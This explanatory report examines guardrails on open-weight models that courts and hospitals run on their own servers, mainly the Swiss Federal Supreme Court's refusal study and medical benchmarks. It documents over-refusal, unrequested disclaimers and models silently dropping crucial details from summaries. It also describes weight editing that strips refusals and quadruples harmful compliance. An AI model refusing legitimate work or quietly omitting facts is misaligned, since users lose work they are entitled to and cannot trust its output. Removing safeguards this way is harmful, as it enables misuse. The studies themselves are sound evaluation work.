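# Who should control guardrails when institutions run open-weight models on their own premises

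## What are guardrails, and which of them does an institution control when it runs the model itself?

In artificial intelligence, a guardrail is anything that limits what a model will do. Some guardrails come from training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests, such as for help making a bomb. Others are added around the model, such as a filter that blocks certain answers or a person who reads the output before anyone acts on it. When people use a chatbot over the internet, the company behind the service manages most of these guardrails, and users seldom notice them until the model refuses a request.

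Courts, hospitals and government agencies increasingly download models and run them on premises (on computers they operate themselves), without sending data back to the organisation that trained and released the model (the developer). The developer then cannot see what the institution (the deployer) does with the model. This leaves open who should decide what the model refuses. The developer made the first choices, often with the general public in mind. The institution knows its own work and is accountable for it, and a legislature or regulator may also want a say.

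A language model can be downloaded because it is a file of numbers, called weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes weights as the parameters that define a model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different parts of its input. Training sets the weights, and everything the model has learned, including facts and the tendency to refuse requests, is stored in that one file, with no separate safety component that the developer could lock.

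An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two such models. The smaller has 20.9 billion parameters in a 12.8-gibibyte file and runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. The larger has 116.8 billion parameters and fits on a single data-centre graphics processor. Open-weight models are usually not fully open source, because most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and training code.

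### Why institutions bring models in-house

Confidentiality is the most common reason given for running models locally. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) describes lawyers and courts that use small local models to keep case files away from commercial cloud providers. It mentions the American CLOUD Act of 2018, under which US authorities can require American providers to hand over data, including data stored abroad. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court has been moving since 2021 towards a fully internal alternative to ChatGPT, called ChatTF. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports that the court's clerks and magistrates use local models to draft translations and summaries in languages they already master, so they can check the output.

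Hospitals have the same worry about patient records. University Hospital Bonn built a system for radiology and has since made it a permanent service for more than 10,000 employees. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) lists the reasons: confidentiality, sovereignty over the data, and compliance with privacy law (the GDPR in Europe and HIPAA in the United States). *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) explains that local operation makes compliance easier in healthcare, finance and the public sector because the data stay within the organisation's own area of responsibility, which removes the question of whether a provider in a third country might gain access.

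A local system can still be insecure. The Bonn system depends on open-source components, code that loads the model and networked support services, any of which could leak data. The hospital also had to reach agreements on data protection, information security, compliance and staff training before clinicians could use the system.

Cost is a weaker argument for local servers than it first looks. *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* (2026), a paper on running models on local servers, estimates the costs for a mid-sized hospital. Fifteen requests a second for 12 hours a day make 648,000 requests daily, which would cost $900,000 a year at the prices of OpenAI's hosted GPT-4o. One server with four graphics processors can handle that load for a one-time cost of $150,000. But that figure excludes electricity and maintenance staff, and the traffic is heavy, equivalent to about 65 requests a day from each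 of Bonn's 10,000 employees. At a tenth of that traffic, the cloud bill would fall to $90,000 a year, while the server would still cost $150,000.

Running the model locally also makes an institution less dependent on the supplier, who can change a hosted model without notice or retire it. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026) describes a small open-weight model that, after fine-tuning to extract facts from radiology reports, matched a leading hosted model on that task. The paper lists having a "frozen and version-controlled" model among the advantages of local use. A hospital that validates such a model knows that the same model is still running months later.

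### The layers, and who sets them

The table lists the guardrails roughly in order, from the making of the model to its daily use. "Host" means whoever runs the hosted service, which may be the developer or a cloud company that offers the developer's models.

| Guardrail | What it does | Who sets it in a hosted service | Who sets it on premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of training data | Limits what the model knows | Developer | Developer, before release; the institution can add material through further training |
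| Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline certain requests | Developer | Developer sets the starting point; the institution can alter it |
| System prompt | Gives standing instructions ahead of every request | Institution, underneath rules that the developer reserves to itself | Institution |
| Filters on requests and answers | Block text in forbidden categories | Host; the institution can adjust them within limits | Institution, if it installs any |
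| Access rights | Determine who may use the model, and with which records | Host admits the institution; the institution admits its staff | Institution |
| Logging | Keeps a record of requests and answers | Host, alongside any records the institution keeps | Institution |
| Human review | Has a person check flagged or important output | Host's staff for suspected misuse; the institution's staff for the work itself | Institution |

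Training data is the layer an institution controls least. A model trained without text on a subject can produce little about it, whatever instructions it gets. For the gpt-oss models, OpenAI filtered harmful material out of the training text, especially hazardous knowledge about biosecurity. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research and concludes that removing a whole scientific or engineering domain can leave a durable gap in a model's knowledge, while removing examples of a simpler tendency, such as toxicity, does not have a lasting effect. It also cites work that found the filtering of gpt-oss ineffective, so the details of the filter evidently matter. A laboratory that studies dangerous pathogens might notice the effects of filtering, though a court translating judgments probably never would.

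Most of the friction arises from refusal training. A refusal policy is the set of rules, written or implicit, that determine which requests a model declines. OpenAI (2025) publishes its own in the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. They should follow instructions except in categories that require "refusal or safe completion". A safe completion is an answer that gives as much help as is safe. The company trained the gpt-oss models to follow its safety policies by default, so an agency that downloads one gets OpenAI's refusal policy along with the weights.

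The institution can't turn the policy off with a setting, but it can change the weights, either by fine-tuning (further training on its own examples) or by weight editing (altering the parameters directly to change one behaviour). A customer of a hosted service normally has no access to the weights. Some hosts sell fine-tuning, but they run it on their own machines and set the terms.

### Refusals, over-refusals and disclaimers

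Wuhrmann and colleagues count a response as a refusal when the model declines a task for reasons of content or ethics. Often everyone wants the model to refuse, but in over-refusal it declines a legitimate request because the request resembles a harmful one. For example, if someone asks how to kill a frozen program, the model might reply that it cannot help with killing. Researchers have built test sets of harmless questions like this. XSTest, one of the best known, has 250, and current models pass most of them. Models still have more trouble with legitimate requests about material that really is grim, which a criminal court handles every day.

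A disclaimer is an unrequested warning or comment that a model adds to work it has otherwise done. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a related, harmless case in which a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI wants its model to mention the heavy regulation and competitive market and write the plan. It considers an answer that begins by asking the user to justify the venture ethically to be a violation. If the model wrote the plan but put a paragraph of moral concern at the top, that paragraph would be a disclaimer.

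Wuhrmann and colleagues show that models can respond very differently to the same request, in this case to summarise a passage from a public Swiss ruling. Meta's Llama 3.3 refused, Google's Gemma 4 wrote the summary with a content warning, and Alibaba's Qwen3 wrote it without one. A test that counts only refusals would score Gemma and Qwen the same, but the difference matters to a court because staff can take an added comment as an attempt to influence their view of the case.

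### Guardrails around the model

The system prompt is the easiest guardrail to change because it is only text. In its hosted service, OpenAI separates hard rules, which no customer can override, from defaults such as tone, format and point of view, which customers can change. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to follow a similar ranking. They prioritize a system message, from whoever runs the model, over a message from whoever builds an application on it, and prioritize both over the user's message. OpenAI said it did this to let each party control guardrails at its own level. An institution that both runs the model and builds the application controls the top two levels.

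Although the system message ranks above the user's messages, a model does not always follow it. In OpenAI's tests with user messages designed to override the system message, the smaller gpt-oss model scored 0.64, the larger 0.78, and the company's hosted o4-mini 0.92. OpenAI warns that system messages may therefore be less effective at preventing misuse in the gpt-oss models than in its own service. A system message does not reliably override trained refusals either, and a user's mention of working for a court can even increase them, as Kucherenko and colleagues found with several small models.

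Filters are software separate from the model, and they are where hosted and on-premises use differ most. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, lets every customer choose how severe content must be before the filter acts, but turning a filter partly or fully off requires Microsoft's approval. Only "managed customers" may apply for full control, and the company's documentation says it is not currently possible to become one. An institution that runs the model on its own premises has no filter unless it adds one. OpenAI cautions that businesses may need extra safeguards to match the protections built into its hosted products. Institutions can download such safeguards, including the policy classifier in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, a separate model that checks text against a written policy. But as Casper and colleagues point out, anyone with access to the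 model can trivially disable an external filter. An institution can therefore use a filter to restrain its staff, but the filter can't restrain the institution itself, which can turn it off at any time.

A host also monitors how people use its service. Microsoft checks requests and answers for harmful content in real time and analyses them for patterns that suggest a breach of its terms. Authorised Microsoft employees may read what the software flags, unless the customer has obtained approval for modified monitoring. For services in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are located there too. This is reasonable protection against misuse, but it is awkward for a criminal court, because the passages most likely to trigger a filter for violence or sexual content are often the ones the court most wants to keep confidential. Running the model in-house removes this conflict between confidentiality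 and the host's guardrails, because there is no longer a host.

Access, logging and review then fall to the institution, since none of them comes with the weights. Wherever the model runs, *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (2026) recommends letting the system retrieve only the records a task needs, keeping logs that someone can audit, and setting out when a doubtful case goes to a person. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls human oversight essential in some safety-critical uses, but notes that people tend to trust automated output more than they should and cannot always keep pace with it.

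### What the developer gives up

Bengio and colleagues write that the safeguards of open-weight models are easier to remove than those of closed models, and that nobody can undo the release of a model's weights. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which makes a model harder to find, but copies that people have already stored keep working.

A developer can withdraw a faulty update to a model it hosts, but it cannot recall weights that institutions have already downloaded. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had no means of taking back and which was being downloaded more than three million times a month. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*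 (Zhang, 2026) lists updating filters, revoking access and monitoring use as options that a developer loses when it releases the weights. The developer receives no usage data from an on-premises system and cannot push a correction to it. It can publish a better version, but each institution decides whether to install it.

The frozen model that the radiology researchers valued does not drift, but it also goes unrepaired unless someone on the staff learns of a fault and replaces the file. The institution can also introduce faults itself. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something else, and standard tests often failed to show the damage. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own discharge letters could weaken the model's refusals in this way, and the developer would have no data that could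 reveal the problem.

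## What happened when a supreme court's models refused criminal cases?

The Swiss Federal Supreme Court has 40 judges and more than 170 clerks, hears between 7,000 and 8,000 appeals a year, and develops and runs its own computer systems. According to the Swiss Federal Audit Office's audit summary, *Use of artificial intelligence* (2026), the court began using AI in 2021 to check the anonymisation of its judgments and introduced ChatTF in 2025. More is publicly known about model refusals at this court than at any other institution, largely because its head of IT, Daniel Brunner, co-wrote a study of them.

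### How the court uses ChatTF

ChatTF (TF stands for *Tribunal fédéral*, the court's French name) is a chat window with a choice of models. In *Künstliche Intelligenz am Bundesgericht*, a set of slides for Swiss law librarians, Brunner (2025) explained that the models are colour-coded. Those marked in green run inside the court, and staff can give them confidential text unaltered. Those marked in grey, such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, run elsewhere, so staff must first remove anything sensitive, and ChatTF helps them anonymise the request. By May 2026, the in-house models included Meta's Llama 3.3 and the Swiss-developed Apertus, according to Brunner (2026) in *Open Source AI @ Swiss Federal Supreme Court*.

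Anonymisation protects the people in a case, but it can do little to prevent refusals, because the text of a rape case still describes the rape after the names are removed.

Under the court's own rules, staff may use ChatTF only for professional requests and should prefer the in-house models. They must check the results critically and are responsible for how they use them. By 2026 nobody could use ChatTF without training, and a court professional decided every case. Brunner's list of lessons also includes "No Drafting!", which evidently refers to judgments, since he lists answering an email among the uses. So the court already controlled the guardrails around the model, such as access and human review, but the refusal training inside Llama 3.3 was Meta's.

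### A test made from the court's own rulings

Wuhrmann and colleagues write that criminal material routinely triggers refusals and warnings at the court. They give no count of these from the court's logs, but they built a test, TF-RefusalBench, from its published rulings.

The researchers started with more than 15,000 documents that the criminal division has issued since 2000. They kept paragraphs of over 1,000 characters that contained at least one word from a list of obscene, sexual and violent terms, which left 648 passages. Three language models compared the passages in pairs and picked the one describing the more severe harm. The researchers turned these comparisons into a ranking and kept the top 100. Of those, 89 belong to a category for sexual content and content involving minors, and 11 describe physical violence.

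The researchers ranked passages by severity, which is a property of the text and doesn't depend on any model's behaviour. Collecting passages that models refuse would have been simpler, but it would have tied the test to the models that helped to build it and given an advantage to models that resemble them. The cut-off was less independent of model behaviour. The researchers stopped at 100 passages because refusals and disclaimers became rare further down the ranking.

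Seventy-one of the passages were originally in German and 29 in French. The researchers wanted each one in German, French, Italian and English, but most mainstream models refused to translate some of them. The researchers instead used Grok 4.3, an xAI model with weaker safeguards, which gave them 400 versions. For each version they wrote six translation requests and seven summary requests, varying the language of the output and of the instruction, for a total of 5,200 prompts. Each model answered every prompt three times, and three other models judged by majority vote whether each answer was a refusal or contained a disclaimer.

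The judges agreed almost perfectly on refusals and fairly well on disclaimers. Nobody compared their verdicts with those of human raters, so the disclaimer rates in particular are approximate. A person who handles such material at work reviewed a sample of the passages and found them representative of that material.

| Model | Summaries refused | Translations refused | Summaries with a disclaimer | Translations with a disclaimer |
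|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 7.2% | 6.4% | 3.7% | 9.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (OpenAI) | 14.7% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Apertus 70B (Swiss AI Initiative) | 0.0% | 0.2% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3 32B (Alibaba) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.2% | 26.5% |

The five models behaved quite differently when given the same texts and instructions. GPT-OSS refused about one in seven summaries but never added a disclaimer. Gemma almost never refused, but it attached a warning to more than a quarter of its translations.

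A model can also do the task but leave out the worst details without saying so. One judge model flagged this in 12.3% of Llama's summaries. That figure is unreliable, because the judge models' ratings often differed and every summary omits something. But the researchers also read some summaries and found that Llama sometimes dropped crucial details of the offence. This may be worse for a court than a refusal, because a clerk notices a refusal immediately but might notice a missing fact only by rereading the original.

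All these rates come from the hardest texts. Wuhrmann and colleagues warn against reading them as failure rates in deployment, and the vast majority of the criminal division's rulings contain no such sensitive material. The researchers also accept that models are expected to refuse such texts or add disclaimers in ordinary use outside criminal law. Neither their study nor Brunner's slides report how often ChatTF refuses in daily use.

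### The effects of language and chance

Switzerland's highest court publishes its rulings in German, French and Italian, so a model that refuses more often in one language affects some staff more than others. Llama refused 13.6% of translations into French, about seven times the 1.9% it refused into German. GPT-OSS's refusal rate varied less, from 4.4% for English to 9.0% for Italian.

Disclaimers were most common in translations into English, where Gemma added them to 41.2% of its outputs and Apertus to 20.4%. The averages in the table overstate how often the court would see disclaimers, because they include English, which isn't one of its working languages. For translations into German, French and Italian alone, the rate falls from 26.5% to about 22% for Gemma and from 8.1% to about 4% for Apertus.

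Writing the instruction in the language of the source passage instead of the language of the output also raised the odds of a refusal, by a factor of 1.6 for Llama and 2.6 for GPT-OSS. Wuhrmann and colleagues consider this their cleanest result about language because the passage stayed the same and only the instruction changed. Most of their other comparisons involve machine translations, which may soften or sharpen the original wording. They attribute the differences to uneven safety training across languages but report no direct test of that explanation.

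Even with everything held constant, a model didn't always give the same kind of answer. The researchers set the models to choose words with some randomness, as chatbots normally do, and attribute 27% of the variation in refusals and disclaimers to chance. Across the five models, 81.1% of prompts drew no refusal or disclaimer in three attempts, 12.9% drew one in one or two attempts, and 6.0% drew one in all three. About two thirds of the prompts that ever drew a refusal or disclaimer therefore did so only some of the time.

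A clerk whose request is refused can therefore often get an answer by trying again. This is a poor way to run a court's translation service, but it costs nothing. Because a second try can succeed, an institution also can't judge a model by asking each question once.

### Telling the model where it works

Wuhrmann and colleagues tested two remedies on Llama 3.3. They chose it because lawyers commonly use it and because it was the only one of the five models that both refused and added disclaimers at substantial rates. The first remedy was a system prompt.

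A one-sentence statement in the system prompt that the model was an assistant at the court halved the refusal rate and reduced disclaimers. A longer version, which described the work and explicitly permitted the model to reproduce disturbing material, mainly removed disclaimers and had only a moderate effect on refusals. Refusals fell further when the system prompt was in the same language as the request.

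The halving may be partly due to how the researchers chose their prompts. To save computing time, they tested the system prompts on only 500 of the 5,200 prompts, once each. They chose 250 that Llama had refused or answered with a disclaimer, and 250 that it had answered without one. Because chance plays a large part in the results, many prompts that failed the first time will succeed the second time, whatever the system prompt contains. A fair comparison needs a fresh run of the same 500 prompts without a system prompt. The researchers list an empty system prompt as one of their conditions, but don't say clearly whether they ran it again or reused the earlier answers.

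The results for all five models imply that a prompt that drew a refusal or disclaimer on one run would do so again on the next about 64% of the time. The rate would therefore drop by about a third even without a remedy. If the researchers reused the old answers, the sentence about the court may have prevented only about a fifth of the refusals that would otherwise have occurred, rather than half. This estimate is rough because Llama's refusals may be more or less consistent than the five-model average.

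The comparison between system prompts doesn't have this problem, because the researchers tested each one on the same 500 prompts under the same conditions. The short statement does seem to have worked better against refusals than the explicit permission. The researchers want a larger analysis before they rely on any of these differences.

### Changing the weights

The second remedy was editing the model's weights to counter its trained tendency to refuse. This worked on the court's texts, and the researchers also measured its other effects.

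| Measure | Original Llama 3.3 | Edited Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals on TF-RefusalBench | 6.8% | 0% |
| Disclaimers on TF-RefusalBench | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| Refusals of harmless questions (XSTest) | 3.6% | 0% |
| Harmful-compliance rate (HarmBench) | 14.5% | 55.5% |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 71.5 | 64.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 81.3 | 80.6 |

Translation quality hardly changed. The three judges lowered their average marks by 0.01 to 0.09 points on a five-point scale. Summaries may have improved, since the share with softened or missing details fell from 12.3% to 3.7%, though the earlier doubts about that measure still apply. The reduction in disclaimers may be smaller than it looks, because the starting rate of 7.9% doesn't match the earlier results for the same model, which average about 6.6%.

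The court needed a model that would translate descriptions of crimes, but the edited model was also much more willing to help someone commit them. It carried out nearly four times as many requests as the original model on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests.

How much this matters depends on who can use the model, which at the court is a few hundred trained employees on an internal system. The edit adds little to what outsiders can already do, because anyone can download an edited version of the same model published by others, and that version complied with 82.5% of the HarmBench requests. The difference between 55.5% and 82.5% suggests that the damage depends on how the edit is done. Wuhrmann and colleagues released neither their edited weights nor the prompts they used to make them.

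The lower TruthfulQA score may be the more relevant drawback for a court. The edited model lost 7.1 points on this test, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A clerk using the model for translation can spot errors by checking the original text, but has no such text to check when asking a general question. Brunner advises staff to use a search engine for specific information, which would limit the harm, but his slides also list "an encyclopedia on demand" among the court's uses of AI.

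It is unclear whether the court ever put the edited model into service, or whether judges or clerks used it in their daily work. Wuhrmann and colleagues write in their ethics statement that it is "deployed on-premise behind institutional access control", but in their appendix they report only that one IT practitioner at the court tested it informally, saw fewer refusals and found it wordier. Brunner's slides from the month before list Llama 3.3 but no edited version.

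### Choosing another model

Wuhrmann and colleagues recommend weight editing for criminal law, but their results point to a simpler option, which is to choose a model that doesn't refuse. Unmodified Qwen3 refused nothing and added no disclaimers, so it did better on these two measures than the edited Llama. The researchers had already taken this approach when they used Grok to translate the passages that other models refused.

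The court may not have needed to install anything. By May 2026 ChatTF offered Apertus next to Llama, and the large version of Apertus refused almost none of the test prompts. If the court runs that version, a clerk whose request Llama refuses could send it to Apertus in the same window and would usually get an answer, sometimes with an unwanted comment. But Brunner's slides don't give the size of the court's version, and a smaller Apertus refused some criminal texts in another study.

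Refusals are only one consideration in choosing a model. The researchers didn't compare the quality of the five models' translations, because their judges didn't agree closely enough. They note that the court chose its model before the study, for reasons they didn't assess. In the slides, Brunner quotes Antoine Bosselut, a computer scientist at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, as saying that a model's values are connected with those of its creators and that Switzerland should build its own model. A Swiss court might hesitate to rely on a Chinese model for this reason, although the same argument applies to an American one.

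The safety evidence is also incomplete, because the researchers measured harmful compliance only for Llama. Qwen3's perfect score on the court's texts might mean that it distinguishes well between translating a description of a crime and assisting with one, or that it refuses very little in general. An institution that picks the model with the fewest refusals could therefore weaken its safeguards, just as it could by editing the weights, but it would have less reason to suspect that it had done so.

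Still, choosing a model has practical advantages over changing one. The developer's tests still apply to the file the institution runs, and the institution doesn't need to check whether a licence such as Llama's permits the change. It only has to decide which developer's refusal policy suits its work. Wuhrmann and colleagues also hope that developers will use TF-RefusalBench to find and reduce such refusals before release. Courts would then not have to make that decision, but developers would still set the policy.

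### When a mention of the court makes things worse

In October 2026, Kucherenko and colleagues reported what looks like the opposite of the system-prompt result. They tested four smaller models, each with about 8 billion parameters or fewer, which a lawyer could run on a single good graphics card. In some requests, the user first claimed to be either a defence lawyer or legal counsel at a national supreme court. The researchers adapted the second claim from prompts that a national supreme court uses.

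The first test used 1,000 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, on subjects such as violence and illegal acts. In English, the supreme-court claim raised the refusal rate from 7.3% to 13.2% in Llama 3.1, from 10.7% to 21.8% in Gemma 4 and from 5.6% to 12.2% in Apertus. Qwen3's rate rose from 2.2% to 2.6%, which could be chance. In Gemma and Apertus, the honest-sounding claim caused more refusals than an open attempt to override the model's restrictions.

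The effect was much larger in some other languages. Apertus refused 1.4% of the French questions without the claim and 25.1% with it, but in German the rate rose only from 1.9% to 3.5%. Llama's refusal rate in German more than tripled, to 53.3%.

The researchers then asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of real Swiss criminal judgments. With the claim added, Llama's refusal rate rose from 19.0% to 40.3% across three languages. Most of that increase came from English, where the rate rose from 18.8% to 69.0%. In French and German together it rose from about 19% to 26%, which is a better guide to what would happen in a Swiss court. Apertus's rate rose from 1.1% to 19.3% in French and changed little in the other languages. Gemma and Qwen refused almost nothing, with or without the claim. The effect appeared in three of the four models on the artificial questions and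 in two on the real judgments.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain why a mention of the court helped in one and hurt in the other.

| | Wuhrmann and colleagues | Kucherenko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Where the court comes up | In the system prompt | In the user's request |
| Models | Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | Four models of about 8 billion parameters or fewer |
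| Tasks | Translation and summary | Answering questions and extracting information |
| Choice of prompts | Half had already drawn a refusal or disclaimer | No selection by earlier refusals |
| Randomness in the answers | Normal setting | Minimum setting |
| Effect on refusals | Fell by half | Rose in most models on questions and in half of them on rulings |

The position of the statement is an obvious possible explanation. Developers often train models to trust the system prompt more than the user, and any user can claim to work for a court. People who try to trick a model into giving harmful answers also invent official roles, so a model may have learned to distrust such claims. But neither study tested the same sentence in both positions on the same model, and the models also differed in size. Kucherenko and colleagues don't claim to know the cause, but they suggest that models are already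 close to refusing questions about crime, and that the claim leads them to refuse some of these questions.

The October study is the better-designed measurement. It compared every prompt with and without the claim and didn't choose prompts that had failed before, so its increases can't come from the selection problem that makes the halving in Llama 3.3 hard to interpret. The size of the increase depends on the claim's exact wording. In one check on English questions about sexual subjects, a paraphrase of the supreme-court claim raised Apertus's refusals from 29 to 55 out of 200. The two studies share an author, Andrei Kucharavy, so they are not fully independent.

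Guides to using AI often recommend that users state their role, but with some small models this backfires, and the result can change with the language. A court that wants to use such a statement would have to test it in its own model, in each language its staff use.

### A German project for civil cases

Germany's judiciary is also developing its own model, for different kinds of cases. The justice administrations of Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia are building the *Generatives Sprachmodell der Justiz* (GSJ, or generative language model for the judiciary) with the University of Cologne and the Technical University of Munich (TUM). TUM's *Generative Language Model for the Judiciary (GSJ)* cites the confidentiality of court files as the reason for running the model locally and choosing open weights.

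The Ministerium der Justiz Nordrhein-Westfalen's *Wie ist der aktuelle Stand bei KI-Themen in der Justiz NRW?* (2026), a report to the state parliament, describes a more ambitious tool than ChatTF. It would draft the facts section of a judgment and a timeline of events from the case file. About 30 judges helped choose these tasks. The project has around 10,000 files from North Rhine-Westphalia, all about traffic or tenancy law, and six people with legal training are preparing them as training material.

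Disputes over rent or car accidents seldom contain the kind of passages that made Llama refuse in Switzerland, and neither the ministry nor TUM mentions refusals. The project could still affect guardrails, because the plan is to train an open-weight model further on court files, which can accidentally weaken the model's refusals. As of April 2026 that training had not begun. TUM had demonstrated a prototype on real files with an existing open-weight model, and the project was waiting for its automatic anonymisation to be ready for use.

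## Do hospitals need different guardrails from the ones developers ship?

The hospitals that have described their local systems in detail report trouble with wrong answers rather than the refusals that criminal courts encounter, even though hospital staff write about overdoses, abuse, suicide and sedation as routinely as courts write about violence. Neither University Hospital Bonn nor the university hospital in Magdeburg reports removing or weakening a developer's guardrails. Most of the evidence on refusals in medicine comes from benchmarks. It suggests that models with developers' guardrails refuse harmless clinical questions and also answer dangerous ones.

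### What hospitals run, and what they put around it

In July 2025, 22 radiologists in Bonn used DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, during a week of ordinary work. They could choose from ten ready-made prompts for tasks such as correcting a report, translating it or drafting its conclusion. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* describes what the hospital's officers required for approval. Chats may stay on the system for at most 30 days, the information security officer required a live audit, and staff must pass a course on AI before they can log in. The works council, which represents employees, agreed on condition that use stayed voluntary and that the hospital collected no usage statistics to monitor staff. The ban on such statistics protects employees but also makes misuse harder to notice.

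These measures are all outside the model, so none of them changes what DeepSeek refuses. Three of the 16 radiologists who drafted conclusions with the model reported at least one critical error, meaning an invention, omission or false statement that could harm a patient if nobody corrected it. Two of the 18 who used it to correct reports also did. Nobody reported one in a translation, but only two people had tried that prompt. The prompt for conclusions already included instructions to use only the information in the report and not to speculate, so such instructions are a weak guardrail against invention.

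Magdeburg runs Llama 3.2-Vision 90B, a Meta model that also reads images. *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model* (Grünig, Kriebel and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the model's 322 registered users and received 91 complete answers. Staff used the model for letters, translations and scientific papers, and some clinicians used it for decision support. Forty said it saved them at least half an hour a week. Thirty-four criticised the quality of the answers, 12 of them because of false statements such as invented references. The other complaints concerned performance and file uploads. The survey didn't ask about refusals, so a few of the quality complaints could have been about them, but they were evidently not a common complaint.

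Lausanne University Hospital tested six models with 8 to 24 billion parameters on seven tasks, using French-language patient data, before deciding what to use them for (*“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*, 2026). The best model found a planted fact in a discharge letter almost every time. None satisfied the clinicians who rated their suggestions for diagnosis and treatment. The models were also poor at finding names, dates and other identifying details. Their best score was 0.34 out of 1, while a much older type of model that the hospital had trained for this task scored 0.94. A hospital that wants to strip identities from its records would therefore do better with the specialised model than with a small chat model.

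Chinese hospitals adopted local models much faster. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and *DeepSeek’s AI in hospitals is ‘too fast, too soon’* (Shen) counted at least 300 hospitals using the company's models by early March. *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searched the public announcements of the country's top 100 hospitals and found 58 deployments in 48 of them. At least 37 ran on private systems. At the PLA General Hospital in Beijing, for example, data must stay inside the hospital, according to *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek-Based Applications in Healthcare*.

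These hospitals gave the model riskier work than Bonn did. Thirty-five of the 58 deployments were meant to help with diagnosis and 23 to recommend treatment or medication. Only 21 announcements mentioned an assessment before launch, and only five named risks and countermeasures, with all five listing invented answers as a risk. Hospitals may have done more than they described in their social media posts, but the safeguards in these deployments are mostly unknown from the public record.

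### How often models refuse harmless health questions

The largest measurement comes from Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Health-ORSC-Bench*. They collected 2,306 harmful health prompts from existing test sets and used a language model to rewrite them as harmless requests that still sounded suspicious. They kept only the rewritten prompts that at least four of seven filter models classified as harmless, which left 31,920 prompts on subjects such as self-harm, drug abuse and medical misinformation.

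The researchers scored 30 models on over-refusal and safe completion. The safe-completion rate is meant to measure how often a model acknowledges a risk and still gives substantive, accurate information. In practice, another model labelled each answer, and both partial and full answers counted toward the rate.

The table shows over-refusal rates for some open-weight models on the hardest 1,000 or so prompts.

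| Model | Harmless "hard" prompts refused |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B (OpenAI) | 81.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (OpenAI) | 73.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 51.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B (Google) | 51.0% |
| MedGemma 4B (Google, medical) | 47.6% |
| Qwen3 14B (Alibaba) | 32.7% |
| BioMistral 7B (medical) | 10.3% |
| Meditron 7B (medical) | 6.9% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B (Alibaba) | 0.2% |

These figures are a poor guide to how often a doctor would meet a refusal. A prompt counted as hard only if at least ten of the 30 models had refused it, so the average refusal rate had to be at least a third. The models also ran without a system prompt, which a hospital would normally supply. The ranking of the models is more informative. OpenAI's models refused most, as they did with summaries of Swiss criminal cases. But a low refusal rate in one field or model size doesn't guarantee one in another. The 32-billion-parameter version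 of Qwen3 refused nothing when tested on the court's texts, while a smaller version refused about a third of these prompts.

Some of the refusals may also have been right. One prompt asked for a way to reinterpret the colours in a skin image to support a false story about a lesion. Fifteen models declined, and the benchmark counts this as over-refusal, although a dermatologist might well call such a reinterpretation fabricating evidence. People checked the categories of a sample of the original harmful prompts, but models judged whether the rewritten prompts were harmless.

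A low refusal rate isn't enough either. Meditron refused few prompts, but its safe-completion rate was below 10%, so its responses usually contained nothing useful.

### Filters that stop the wrong questions

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of what clinicians would experience, because it tests filters on 1,000 harmless questions drawn from material for the US medical licensing exam. Three downloadable filters blocked between 3.8% and 7.4% of them. The questions Meta's Llama Guard blocked included one about relieving breathlessness in dying patients and one about preventing sedatives from suppressing breathing in intensive care.

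The same filters caught more than 90% of 1,100 harmful medical requests. By contrast, OpenAI's hosted moderation service blocked only 0.2% of the harmless questions but missed more than half of the harmful requests. None of the four did well at both blocking harmful requests and allowing harmless ones.

Whether a filter is worth using depends on the model behind it. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of the harmful requests without a filter and 0.1% with Llama Guard in front. But without the filter, the model usually explained the danger or pointed to proper care when it declined. Its score for such help fell from 96.2% to 1.3% with Llama Guard, because the filter blocked requests before the model could respond. A filter would prevent more harm with a model that often answers dangerous requests.

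### What clinical fine-tuning does to safety

Hospitals and medical AI companies fine-tune models to make them better at medicine, usually without intending to change what the models refuse. Li and colleagues compared several medical models with general chat models from the same families. A language model judged the answers, and medical reviewers checked a sample of its verdicts.

| General model | Unsafe answers | Medical model | Unsafe answers |
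|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | Medical-Finetuned | 4.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | Aloe Beta | 23.9% |
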